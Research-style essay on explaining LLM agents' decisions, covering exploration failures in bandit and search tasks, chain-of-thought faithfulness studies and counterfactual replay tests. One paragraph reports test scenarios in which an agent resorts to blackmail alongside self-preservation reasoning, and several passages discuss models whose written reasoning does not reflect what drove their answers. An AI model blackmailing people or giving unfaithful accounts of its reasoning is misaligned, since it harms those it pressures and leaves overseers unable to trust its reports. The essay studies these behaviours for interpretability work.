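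Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) show in *Semantic Bandits* that meaningful names can also do great harm. They gave three models a choice among options worth 75, 50 and 25 points. The names were either random strings or ranks such as "Highest" and "Lowest", and in some runs the researchers swapped the ranks so that "Highest" was the worst option. The table shows how much reward each model lost when the task was to recommend clothing. A score of 0 means the model always chose the best option, and 1 means it always chose the worst.

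| Chooser | Random strings | Correct ranks | Swapped ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.47 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| UCB1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

OLMo followed the names and never found out what rewards the other options gave. It could look like an excellent learner when the ranks were correct, but the runs with swapped ranks showed its reliance on names. Gemini usually did about as well as UCB1, but misleading descriptions of the clothes raised its loss to 0.56.

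Austin and colleagues also lowered all the rewards by 100 points, to −25, −50 and −75. The models then explored more, although the differences between options were unchanged and UCB1's choices would not have been affected. An explainer should therefore consider that an agent may have switched options because the rewards were negative. The researchers ran each condition only ten times, so small differences between models may not be reliable.

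Larger models have also explored too little. JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Explore*, gave models a limited number of tries at three search tasks. In one, the model had to find the highest point of a hidden curve with several low peaks and one tall, narrow peak. Models often found a low peak early and used most of their remaining tries near it. With 48 tries, GPT-5, set to reason as little as possible, reached 72% of the maximum score. A simple program that spread 80% of its tries across the whole range reached 97%.

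In another task, GPT-5 searched a tree where the branches that looked good at first led to poor results. It scored 63%, but 94% when the researchers divided its 48 tries among four separate runs and kept the best result. They proved that dividing the tries can't beat the best possible plan for a single run, so the improvement shows how far the model's single runs were from that plan. Neither study tested the most capable models available at the end of 2026, which may explore better.

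These results matter for explaining an agent that does not explore. If a coding agent keeps its first idea for an entire task, an onlooker may assume it considered and rejected the alternatives, when it may never have tried them.

### When the agent gives a reason

The coding agent wrote that it wanted to check whether anything else had broken, which has the form of a reason explanation. But the same policy produced both that sentence and the command to run the tests, and the agent might have run them without writing the sentence.

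Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, argue that one sample of a model's reasoning is not enough to establish what influenced its decision, because the model could have produced many others. They have the model rewrite its reasoning until the content of a particular sentence no longer appears, then measure how much the outcome changes. In test scenarios where a model acting as an agent resorts to blackmail, sentences about self-preservation had little effect on whether the model chose blackmail, although someone reading a single transcript could easily have taken self-preservation to be the motive.

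Macar and colleagues found that a hint can change a model's answer even if the model never mentions it. The hint affects the reasoning gradually, and its influence persists even if the researchers then remove the hint.

Other tests deliberately corrupt the reasoning. *RFEval* (2026) inserts a flawed argument and counts the response as unfaithful if the model corrects the mistake without saying so, because the written reasoning then doesn't account for the answer. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) corrupts single steps and checks whether the model still gets the right answer. On a scale where 1 means that a step was essential, the average was 0.41, and it rose to 0.88 after the researchers removed the less important steps. This suggests that much of the original reasoning was dispensable, but the analysis covered only ten questions.

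Statements such as "let me test whether" may be more informative than most. *Thought Anchors* (2025) found that sentences in which a model plans or deals with its uncertainty influenced the final answer more than sentences in which it recalls facts or calculates. A step can also contribute without being essential. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) gives the example of a strong model that is working out a logical expression and can reach the right answer from any point in its reasoning, so removing any single step would make no difference.

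An engineer can test whether the coding agent's stated reason affected its action by having it rewrite the text many times, starting just before "Let me check whether anything else broke", and comparing the versions that give this reason with those that don't. If the agent reruns the tests in 90% of the versions with the reason and 88% of those without it, stating the reason made little difference. If the figures are 90% and 15%, the sentence helped cause the agent to rerun the tests. Letting the model produce the alternatives is better than writing them by hand, because Macar and colleagues found that edits from outside the model had small and unstable effects.

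That still doesn't show that the reason is true. To test it, the engineer has to change the fact it mentions. An agent that reruns its tests to find out whether anything broke should do so less often if it can already see that nothing did. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) makes this a general test. A second model reads the first model's explanation and predicts how the first model will answer a changed version of the question. If the explanation is accurate and complete enough, it should help the second model predict correctly.

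### Can explanations by goals be reliable?

Montese asks whether explaining an agent's actions by its goals becomes less reliable when the agent contains a language model, and whether reliable explanations are always possible. Language models learn to predict the next token and not to understand language, and Montese argues that this weakens the causal connection between what the model reads and what it does. Explanations by goals depend on that connection.

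The experiments partly support this worry. OLMo's choices followed the names of the options when its task was to earn points, and some models' stated motives had little effect on what they did. Policy graphs are also harder to build for these agents because two runs rarely contain the same text. An observer has to simplify the states greatly to get enough data for each.

But knowing how a model was trained isn't enough to tell what its behaviour responds to. Many of these agents have also been trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards them for results. Whatever the training, the engineer can change a fact that matters to the supposed goal and see whether the agent's behaviour changes too. Ward and colleagues' behavioural definition of intention requires this test, which doesn't rely on what the agent says about itself.

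Such tests are in some ways easier with a language model than with a robot. An engineer who has the model, its complete text and a copy of the software it was working on can restore all three, change one line and run the agent a hundred times, whereas nobody can return a hospital corridor to exactly the state it was in when a robot acted. If the company that made the model has withdrawn it, the engineer can't run these tests, and the agent's own account may be the only evidence left.

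The answer to Montese's second question is probably no, at least for explanations by goals. If the agent reran its tests in only 3 of 100 replays, regardless of what it could see, there is no goal to report, and the explainer should give the probability instead. If it reran them 90 times when the results were cut short and 5 times when it had the full results, the explainer can reasonably say that the agent was trying to recover the missing results.
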